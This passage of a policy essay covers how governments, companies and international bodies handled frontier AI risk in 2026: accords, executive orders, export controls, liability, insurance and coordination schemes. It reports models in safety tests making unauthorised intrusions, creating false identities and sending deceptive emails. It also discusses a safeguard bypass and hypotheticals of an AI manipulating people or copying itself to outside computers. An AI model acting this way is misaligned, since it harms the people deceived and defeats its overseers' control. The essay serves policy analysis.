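| US government | The president, security officials, the Commerce Department | Hacking risks, the lead over China | Export law, and pressure outside it |
| US states | Legislatures and governors | Transparency, serious accidents | Modest fines |
| European Union | The Commission, Parliament and member states | Safety, rights, competitiveness | The AI Act, with large fines |
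| China | Party leaders and ministries | Political control, security, growth | Official review of public AI services |
| Between states | Whichever governments take part | Accidents, sovereignty, relative power | Almost nothing |

The rules are weakest between states, although a global catastrophe would affect all of them.

### What company leaders want

The leaders who called for a slowdown in September 2026 attached conditions to it. Amodei has the most detailed plan, according to Huamani. He wants the leading companies to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with their own offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Amodei also wants democratic governments to help companies coordinate, and then to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

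Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supports pacing development and increasing cooperation across the industry. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements. Elon Musk of SpaceX also backed a slower pace, according to B.T.'s *AI-topchefer stemmer i* (2026), a Danish news report. *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’* (Forsdick, 2026) reports that European executives at Anthropic and Microsoft soon joined the calls.

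In July, employees of AI companies petitioned the American government to help slow the industry down, according to Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026). Several companies' models had recently broken into outside systems during safety tests. That month Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its own tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created false identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the count is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

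By December, OpenAI wanted limits on how powerful superintelligence can become, while Anthropic wanted development to keep pace with safety measures, according to Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI's proposal would require an agreed way to measure power. It is probably harder to agree on how to tell when safety has caught up, as Anthropic's proposal would require, but that approach would let companies keep going if the safety work succeeded.

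Among the leaders who favour slowing down, the main obstacle seems to be trust. Amodei would slow down only as far as his country's lead allows, and most of the others want to slow down together rather than alone, which makes this an assurance game. Some restraint has happened without an agreement. Altman said in September that OpenAI was already pacing itself, "which includes sometimes not training a model", and the company had halted the release of a new model the day before. But a company can stop one project and speed up another, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

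The disagreement with Zuckerberg and Huang seems to be mainly about a fact, namely whether companies can keep their models safe without coordinating.

### An accord that both camps could sign

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to use it the same day.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and release the most advanced models should have four layers of protection:

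- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use. These should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again.
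- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though its steps could become law later. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies had already taken or promised some of the measures.

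Amodei had asked for a slowdown, and Zuckerberg and Huang had rejected one, yet all three signed the accord. They could do so because it doesn't require anyone to slow down. It also sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. Agreements usually turn out this way when the least worried party can veto the terms.

Four layers of checking may also protect less than they seem to. Suppose each layer catches 80% of serious faults. If the layers fail independently, a serious fault gets past all four once in 625 cases (0.2⁴). But if every layer relies on the same tests, and those tests miss a fifth of serious faults, four layers catch no more than one would. The external auditor is the layer most likely to notice something the company has missed, so it matters a great deal who chooses the auditor and what the auditor can see. Amodei's proposal to give evaluators company laptops would help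 with access.

A company that breaks its promise under the accord faces no penalty except embarrassment. As in the race between two developers, a promise alone will hold only if the company would lose more in reputation by breaking it than it would gain by racing. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing". His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

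Trump plans to set up a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). His meeting with AI executives also covered local opposition to data centres, and he said the executives would give more money to schools or help lower energy costs.

Walraven (2026), in *Doomerism does not dominate the AI debate by coincidence*, describes the accord as a little more than 300 words to ward off an end of the world that the signatories themselves had predicted. He argues more broadly that attention to hypothetical dangers distracts people from the harm AI already does. His argument has some merit, because the companies that build AI helped decide which dangers the accord would cover. But the accord also covers models breaking into other people's computers, which is a present harm.

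### A voluntary review

Trump has been reluctant to restrict AI, and said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". But in June he signed an order that gives the government a chance to examine new models. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that he had shelved the order less than two weeks before signing it, and that aides persuaded him the administration couldn't put off a policy indefinitely. They also cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

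Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up the review in two steps. Officials develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the head of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run essential infrastructure. The order specifies that its provisions for this review do not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

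The test focuses on hacking, so it would not necessarily cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen or one that was becoming hard to control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists further gaps: major developers could decline to take part, 30 days might be too short to find the dangers, and the order relies on existing budgets.

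Officials finished the framework's details in August and presented them privately to leading companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and endanger national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. Even the developer's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model during the review, which could reduce the risk from models that companies use internally before release.

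Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be exempt from government review. Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. Reviewing only closed models gives the government less influence over open ones, even though developers can withdraw a closed model after release and nobody can recall an open one. A legal obstacle may explain part of this. According to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026), a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate open-weight models.

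### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government took a much more forceful step. In a confidential letter, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, and they became available again on 1 July.

The department used export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies Americans may send abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis was uncertain. The letter cited a rule that covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners and did not name any such use.

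A second difficulty is whether answering a question counts as exporting a model. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable sees its answers, not its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. In 2016 the department itself wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release.

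The government could reply that rivals can copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, a method called distillation that Anthropic has often warned about. But engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, and the rules on release don't cover finished programs. A Biden-era rule would have provided a clearer basis by creating an export category for model weights, but the Trump administration repealed it in 2025.

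On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech sued. Because access to the models has returned, a court may decide there is no longer a dispute to settle. If so, no judge will have ruled on the main question raised by the American government's most forceful action on the risks of AI, as happened with the Large Hadron Collider.

It is hard to say whether the letter was a mistake. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a warning from Amazon that someone had got round the models' safeguards apparently prompted it. If the warning exposed a serious danger, acting quickly was valuable. The government took 45 years to ban asbestos, during which it published its evidence and defended it in court, but it removed these models within days and published nothing that would let others judge the decision. It was also already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military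 contracts, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it acted out of caution or retaliation.

### Is this a licensing system?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system for AI models. He asks which models the secret framework covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. He makes the case more fully in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, writing that no single step creates a licence but that the steps add up to one.

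Conner's main evidence is how OpenAI released GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing this at the government's request. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release. Conner thinks OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic, and that the export controls now serve as an implicit threat to every developer.

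Conner's reading is reasonable, though it rests on two cases. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, and a request that a company could have refused is not legally a licence, although the difference matters little in practice if no company dares to refuse. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also described a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the previous administration's rules.

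Thierer worries that the arrangement will burden useful innovation. Conner wants stronger regulation and accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he objects to letting a president do so secretly and alone. A president with that power could delay one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give one political party early access to a model before an election.

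Under a proper licensing law, companies would at least know what they had to prove. According to an essay on the legal site Just Security, the administration could not lawfully impose a mandatory permit without authority from Congress, and courts would quickly block an attempt. Informal pressure avoids this check, because when a company agrees to a request, there may be no order to challenge.

The failure here is mostly a lack of trust. Companies don't know which models will cause trouble, and the public can't see whether officials are too strict or too lax. Publishing the thresholds would help, but some secrecy is justified because a detailed test of hacking ability could also teach people how to hack. The government could keep the test itself secret and still publish who decides, how long a review can last and how a company can appeal. In November, The Information reported that the government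 was still refusing to release information about the framework.

### States and Congress

Some American states have gone further than the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, which requires reports within 72 hours. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, though the publicity could cost them more.

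These laws require companies to tell others about the dangers but let each company decide whether to release a model. The laws can still improve decisions by courts, investors and legislators, who learn about accidents that companies might otherwise have kept quiet.

The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill would have banned the enforcement of such laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 that July to remove the ban. In December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It created a team at the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states, and asked officials to draft a national law that would replace conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The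 White House (2026) then proposed a national policy framework, which had not become law by July 2026.

Supporters of a national law reasonably argue that a company following 50 sets of rules may spend its safety budget on lawyers, and that one state's mistake can affect products everywhere. Chemical companies made the same complaint before Congress reformed the chemicals law in 2016. But that reform gave the federal regulator more power in exchange for limits on the states. Removing state AI laws without a federal replacement would leave companies with almost no binding duties on catastrophic risk.

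Members of Congress disagree largely because they want different things from a national law. Some mainly want to protect the industry from state rules, others want safety testing, and others care more about discrimination or jobs. Members have introduced bills on testing and on emergency powers over AI models, but none of the bills that the Center for American Progress and the Congressional Research Service discuss had become law when those organizations wrote about them. In September, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* that experts feared the chance to regulate AI was shrinking as the midterm elections approached.

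The Biden administration issued an AI safety order in 2023. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, though parts of his own June 2026 order resemble it. As with pathogen research, a president can cancel rules that a previous president issued alone.

### Europe has a law, and China has several rules

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sets binding rules, unlike the American order. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, noted this difference when Trump signed the order. The Act has separate rules for uses of AI and for AI models. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, must meet standards for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, test the models and report serious incidents.

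The Act presumes that a model belongs in the second group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This number is easy to check but doesn't directly measure danger, and more efficient training methods could keep a dangerous model below the threshold. Officials can therefore add models below the threshold to the group. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

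The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025. The rules for most high-risk uses were due a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. Another was that governments and companies feared Europe was falling behind. The first reason is a matter of fact and preparation, while the second involves competing interests in faster growth and earlier protection.

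The proposed delay had little to do with catastrophic risk, because the rules for the most powerful models were already in place. The weakness of those rules is that a company that finds them too strict can keep a model out of Europe while selling it elsewhere. Europeans would then lose the model's benefits and still face any danger that crosses borders. The EU's market is large enough that companies will usually prefer to comply, but its influence comes from being a customer, since most leading developers are in the United States and China.

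China regulates AI services more strictly than the United States does, though with different dangers in mind. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Much of this regulation concerns political content. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

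That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

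The essay weakens the claim that Chinese leaders don't take the danger seriously, although it isn't a policy and may have been written partly for foreign readers. If Chinese leaders accept roughly the same facts as Amodei, the obstacles to an agreement are conflicting interests and a lack of trust.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). It is unclear whether that exchange took place.

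Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the governments also did not explain what counts as an incident or what they would have to tell each other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. That comparison is useful because the hotline did not limit weapons but made it easier for one side to explain an accident before the other reacted.

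AI could easily produce accidents of this kind. During tests in 2026, American models entered other companies' systems without anyone intending it. If one of them did the same to a Chinese electricity company, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an attack. A message from Washington might help, but only if they believed it. Agreeing in advance on what evidence to share would make the channel much more useful.

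The two governments got no closer to limiting AI development. Days after the summit, Trump said he had not wanted to do much with China: "Because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported this as a rejection of wider cooperation.

Trump sees AI as a race that only one side can win, so he thinks an agreement would go against his interest by giving away an advantage. Amodei sees more of a trust problem, since he would accept limits if China could be relied on to keep them. Inspections could help with the trust problem but would not persuade a president who believes he is winning. Evidence that the winner could also lose control of AI might persuade him, because he would then give more weight to a catastrophe.

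China's interests are less visible. A country that is behind has reasons to welcome a pause, but also to suspect that the leading country only wants to keep its lead. In Stafford and Trager's model, a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries can prevent a race only when the gap is moderate. The United States has little reason to offer such a bargain if it is ahead "by a lot", as Trump says, but more reason if Chinese models are close behind, as American officials also fear.

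### Who stays outside the wider agreements?

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. One is an independent scientific panel of 40 experts that reviews the evidence and publishes a yearly report. It is meant to inform decisions without recommending particular ones. The other is a Global Dialogue where governments and others discuss policy, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI.

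A trusted scientific panel can reduce disagreements about facts, as ozone research did before the Montreal Protocol. But ozone researchers could measure the damage directly, while forecasts of an AI catastrophe involve systems that don't exist yet. The panel may narrow disputes about accidents and current abilities more easily than disputes about extinction. Leaving out military uses made the panel easier to accept, but it also excluded the area where governments trust each other least.

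On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he thought humanity needed international oversight to keep control of the technology. According to Business AM's *VN-chef Antonio Guterres wil wereldwijd kader* (2026), he also wanted international governance to replace the present monopoly of powerful actors, and investment in poorer countries to stop inequality from growing.

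These two aims may reinforce each other, because poorer countries have more reason to support safety rules if they also get a share of the benefits. They also make agreement harder, because the countries and companies whose consent matters most would have to give up power. A year is very short for such a treaty, given that the ozone negotiators took 13 years after the first clear warning to reach one that asked for much less.

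The United States opposes global rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He objects to who would hold the power, so more evidence about the dangers would not necessarily persuade him. A small country might instead fear that, without global rules, American and Chinese companies will decide for it.

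Smaller groups can agree more easily. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings to each other about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

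The Paris signatories include two of the leading developers but neither of the governments that could force the others to follow. The agreement does not disadvantage those who stay out, whereas the ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that refused to join. A similar restriction would be difficult to impose for AI, because few countries want to give up the best models. Sharing warnings is worthwhile even among a few companies, since a fault in one model may also exist in another.

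### Is a patchwork good enough?

Some observers think this untidy system is better than the alternatives. The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic argument in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He thought governments rarely know enough to settle their goals and compare every option in advance, so they do better by making small changes, watching the results and correcting their mistakes. Rival agencies and interest groups help, because each notices harms that the others would overlook.

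The events of 2026 give this view some support. Companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, employees petitioned for a slowdown, and by the end of September six company leaders had signed an accord that mentioned such break-ins. The accord is weak, but the leaders reached it in months rather than decades. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* similarly argues that the June order, although it rejects mandatory licensing, creates a government test for dangerous abilities that a later law could use.

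Small steps are also easier to reverse if a danger turns out to have been exaggerated. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releasing American models could slow innovation and hand a victory to Chinese rivals. If that happened, officials could quickly loosen a temporary arrangement, while a treaty or a new agency would be harder to undo.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a formal point of control over AI would eventually become a political weapon. It prefers voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's AI centre, which Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed since 2024. The danger of political control is real, but the June letter shows that it exists even without a licensing law. The government still found a way to withdraw two models, without the published standards and appeals that a good law would contain.

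Lindblom's method also depends on seeing the results of each step. Secret reviews make this difficult, because other companies and the public cannot learn from a decision they know nothing about. Tests that cover hacking but may miss other dangers also make it difficult. Rival authorities catch each other's mistakes only if they have separate information and someone can act on what they find. A state that receives a report about a dangerous model, for example, may have no power to stop its release.

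The argument for muddling through is strongest for harms that are limited and quick to appear, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice or an agent breaking into one company. It is much weaker for an irreversible disaster. People who think such a disaster very unlikely can reasonably accept the patchwork and its benefits. Those who share Amodei's fears have to hope that a smaller accident comes first and frightens the governments that have so far refused binding rules.

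## Which procedures can work without agreement among elites?

Waiting for a small accident to frighten governments is a poor plan, because the first accident might not be small. Scholars and campaigners have suggested several procedures that could start while elites still disagree. To compare them, it helps to ask who has to agree before the procedure can start, how it combines people's judgments, what makes people obey the result, and how it could fail.

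### Could a price replace a decision?

A company that builds a dangerous AI system keeps the profits but would bear only a small part of the losses from a disaster. If the law charged it for the expected harm to everyone else, nobody else would need to decide whether the system was worth building. The company would compare its profits with the charge and hold back if the charge was higher.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that American courts hold AI developers strictly liable for the harm their systems cause. Under present law, as he explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, victims have to prove that a developer was negligent, and a developer that took the standard precautions will probably owe them nothing. Strict liability makes people pay for the harm from abnormally dangerous activities however careful they were, and it already covers people who blast with dynamite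 or keep tigers.

Even strict liability stops working once the damage exceeds a company's assets and insurance. Weil told Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. At $10 million a life, that covers 1,000 deaths. Beyond the limit of what it can pay, a company has no financial reason to care whether it kills thousands of people or millions, and no one could sue it after human extinction.

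Weil proposes charging companies for disasters that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, has trouble finding volunteers, and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company would pay for their injuries, plus punitive damages for the danger it created by releasing a system that deceives people. Suppose the company should have known that the release carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, the first risk comes to $1 billion and the second to $80 billion. Courts would spread this $81 billion over the smaller accidents that a company can afford to pay for.

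This could start without any agreement among rival developers. A legislature could pass it, or judges could adopt strict liability themselves by ruling that building advanced AI is abnormally dangerous. Judges would find it harder to extend punitive damages, which now require malice or recklessness and which the Constitution limits in size. In the earlier example, a developer that put its own loss from a catastrophe at 300 gained a net 20 by racing against a careful rival, and racing raised the risk by 10 percentage points. A charge for the expected harm to other people would outweigh that gain if a catastrophe would do them more than 200 in harm.

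Juries would have to estimate the risks, and they would often get them wrong. Weil thinks this is tolerable as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low, because what matters is how much companies expect to pay. Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula for "foom liability", in which damages increased with the number of items an accident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Juries would have to guess less under this formula, but Weil finds it fairly arbitrary.

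A developer who thinks the danger is imaginary will expect to pay little in damages. Weil would therefore make insurance compulsory, and in the version described in a talk announcement (Harvard College, 2026), the required cover rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could go ahead only if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford. The decision would then depend on a more cautious assessment of the risk, without anyone having to win the public argument. This also creates a mild form of the unilateralist's curse, because the insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk will offer the cheapest policy. But insurers lose their own money when they are too optimistic, so they have good reason to allow for this.

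Compulsory insurance could also accidentally become a ban, because a developer that insurers refused to cover would have to stop. An insurer may refuse a system because it is dangerous, or only because there are no past claims to base a premium on. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers pulling back from AI and proposes four policies to build a market.

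Weil's scheme depends above all on how often near misses happen. He calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the insurable limit. With a limit of $10 billion, that is $10 trillion, or the equivalent of a million lives. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the maximum falls to 10,000 lives. At the same value per life, human extinction would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and covering it would take eight million near misses per catastrophe. Liability could make companies much more careful about large accidents, but it could not make them bear the full cost of extinction. And an AI system that behaved well until it could escape human control might produce no near misses.

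Companies might also learn to prevent the visible accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil would set the highest damages for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. Liability would not cover some conduct that increases this risk. A laboratory that publishes its methods may lead its rivals to rush, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that anyone could hold the laboratory liable for what those rivals then do.

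On 30 September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). A month later, however, the president's AI task force wanted to ease liability so that companies would disclose more (Eastland, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). The two aims conflict because a company that expects to be sued has a reason to keep quiet about its near misses. One compromise would be to keep the company liable for an accident but bar victims from using its own report as evidence. American law already keeps federal reports on plane crashes out of lawsuits for damages.

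### Insurance for nuclear accidents

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act for another industry, nuclear power, whose worst accident could bankrupt any company in it. The Act makes reactor owners pay for accidents and waive most of their legal defences after a severe one. In return, it limits what they owe. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever was at fault. With 95 reactors in the pool, the insurance and contributions could cover about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any damage above that.

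The shared pool has never had to pay. The largest claims followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and cost private insurers about $71 million, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. But the damage from Fukushima has passed $90 billion. If a similar accident happened at three American reactors, the industry would pay at most $47.8 billion, or about half of the damage.

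Critics call the liability cap a subsidy that hides part of the cost of nuclear power, while the industry considers it essential for building any new reactor. Both could be right. Weil rejects the model for AI because a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. He adds that regulators know what rules make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet write such rules for advanced AI.

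The shared pool is still worth copying. Each nuclear plant owner may have to pay for the others' accidents, so they all have a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, they set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. A similar pool would give Anthropic and Meta a financial interest in each other's safety, even if they never agreed on how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction.

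### Promises that wait for others

A conditional commitment takes effect only when a stated event happens, often when enough others have joined. The Montreal Protocol could not come into force until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. The event can also be a discovery. Several AI companies have promised to add safeguards, or to stop, if tests show that a model has reached a certain dangerous ability.

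A promise that takes effect only if others make the same promise is well suited to an assurance game. In the earlier example, each of the two developers would lose 700 in a catastrophe. A developer that holds back alone can expect −105, against −90 if both race. If it promises to hold back only once its rival has made the same promise, it avoids the risk of −105 and gets −90 if the rival refuses or 15 if the rival accepts, so it has nothing to lose by promising. Neither side has a reason to cheat afterwards, because racing against a rival that holds back is worth −5, less than the 15 from holding back too.

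If each developer's loss is 300, developers have just as much reason to make the promise but much less reason to keep it, because a developer that secretly races does better than it would under mutual restraint. Such a promise would need inspections and penalties. If the company leaders who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 meant it, they would give up little by making a conditional promise.

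It is harder to decide how many developers must sign before the promise takes effect. If every leading developer has to sign, Meta can block it by refusing. If three or four are enough, those who sign may fall behind those who don't.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes another weakness of promises about dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies that set internal triggers for stricter safeguards, but these policies focus on prevention and give outsiders little information about what would happen if it failed. Suppose a model copies itself to outside computers but cannot improve itself. Nobody has settled whether this is an emergency, whom the developer should tell, or what cloud providers should shut down, so companies would be discussing these questions for the first time during a crisis.

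Mengesha proposes a public registry to which laboratories, cloud providers, operators of essential infrastructure and government agencies would submit "if-then" plans. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and each organisation would state what would make it act, what it would do, and what resources it had set aside. The registry would look for gaps and conflicting plans. Organisations could also post bonds they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

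Companies have little reason to set up such a scheme themselves, because everyone shares the benefit while each company bears its own costs and gives up some freedom to improvise. But the registry could start without worldwide agreement, in one country or with a few companies, as long as their procedures were compatible with those of later members. A similar exchange of plans could help Washington and Beijing define the incidents their new channel is meant for. Mengesha accepts that organisations might submit plans they can't or won't carry out, and that a full set of plans could create false confidence.

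### Can a court or a market settle the facts?

Some disputes among elites are about facts, and a trusted way to settle these would leave less to argue about. In 1967 the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as a science court. Scientists on each side of a technical dispute would present their evidence and cross-examine each other in public. The judges, scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the answer, would rule only on the facts and leave politicians to decide what to do.

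An American presidential advisory group recommended a trial of the science court in 1976. The next year the governor of Minnesota proposed one for a dispute over a high-voltage power line that farmers were resisting, but the two sides could not agree on terms and it never met. So the procedure needs some agreement before it can start, because both camps have to accept the judges and, above all, the question. Whether a power line harms cattle is a factual question, but whether the region needs the line depends partly on what people value. Critics also feared that cross-examination would push scientists to exaggerate, and that a verdict would make uncertain findings look settled.

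A science court would probably not settle how likely AI is to cause extinction, since forecasters who debated the question for eight weeks in 2023 hardly changed their views. It could be more useful on a narrow question, such as how much damage someone could do by bypassing the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. A panel of neutral experts could have heard both sides of that question in private before the Commerce Department sent its letter in June 2026, and then published its finding.

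Robin Hanson proposes a system called futarchy, in which people "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives first define a measure of national welfare. When someone proposes a policy, traders bet on what welfare will be if the government adopts it and, in a separate market, on what it will be if the government doesn't. The government chooses the option with the higher price, and bets on the other option are cancelled. Nobody has to agree about the policy, because traders who think a price is wrong can profit by correcting it.

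There is some evidence that prediction markets are accurate. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) cites an experiment in which a prediction market forecast rates of epidemic disease more accurately than extrapolation from past trends. The paper also lists obstacles: many countries restrict gambling, few people trade in these markets, and traders dislike waiting for their money. At 5% interest, for example, a bet that pays $100 in 2100 is worth less than $3 today.

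Futarchy has a worse problem with extinction risks, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Suppose today's welfare is 100. Rapid AI development would raise it to 120 but carries a 20% chance of extinction, while slow development would raise it to 105 with a 1% chance. If extinction counts as zero, the expected values are 96 and about 104, so slow development is better. But traders get paid only if they survive, so they will price the two policies at about 120 and 105, and the government will choose rapid development.

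Hanson has suggested trading tickets to refuges. The tickets' price would rise as people became more afraid of a disaster. This could work for disasters that a refuge would survive. Traders could also bet on early signs of danger, such as how often AI systems break into outside computers next year. But the forecasters in 2023 expected even the best such signs to narrow their disagreement only slightly.

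### Can an AI mediator help people agree?

A procedure could try to reduce disagreement instead of working around it. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups of people in Britain considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the drafts with the broadest predicted support, members criticised the winning draft, and the first model revised it.

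More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and found them clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms instead of simply repeating the majority view. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

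The 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The system did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Participants wrote to a machine instead of talking to one another, so they had little chance to build the trust that rival companies or governments lack.

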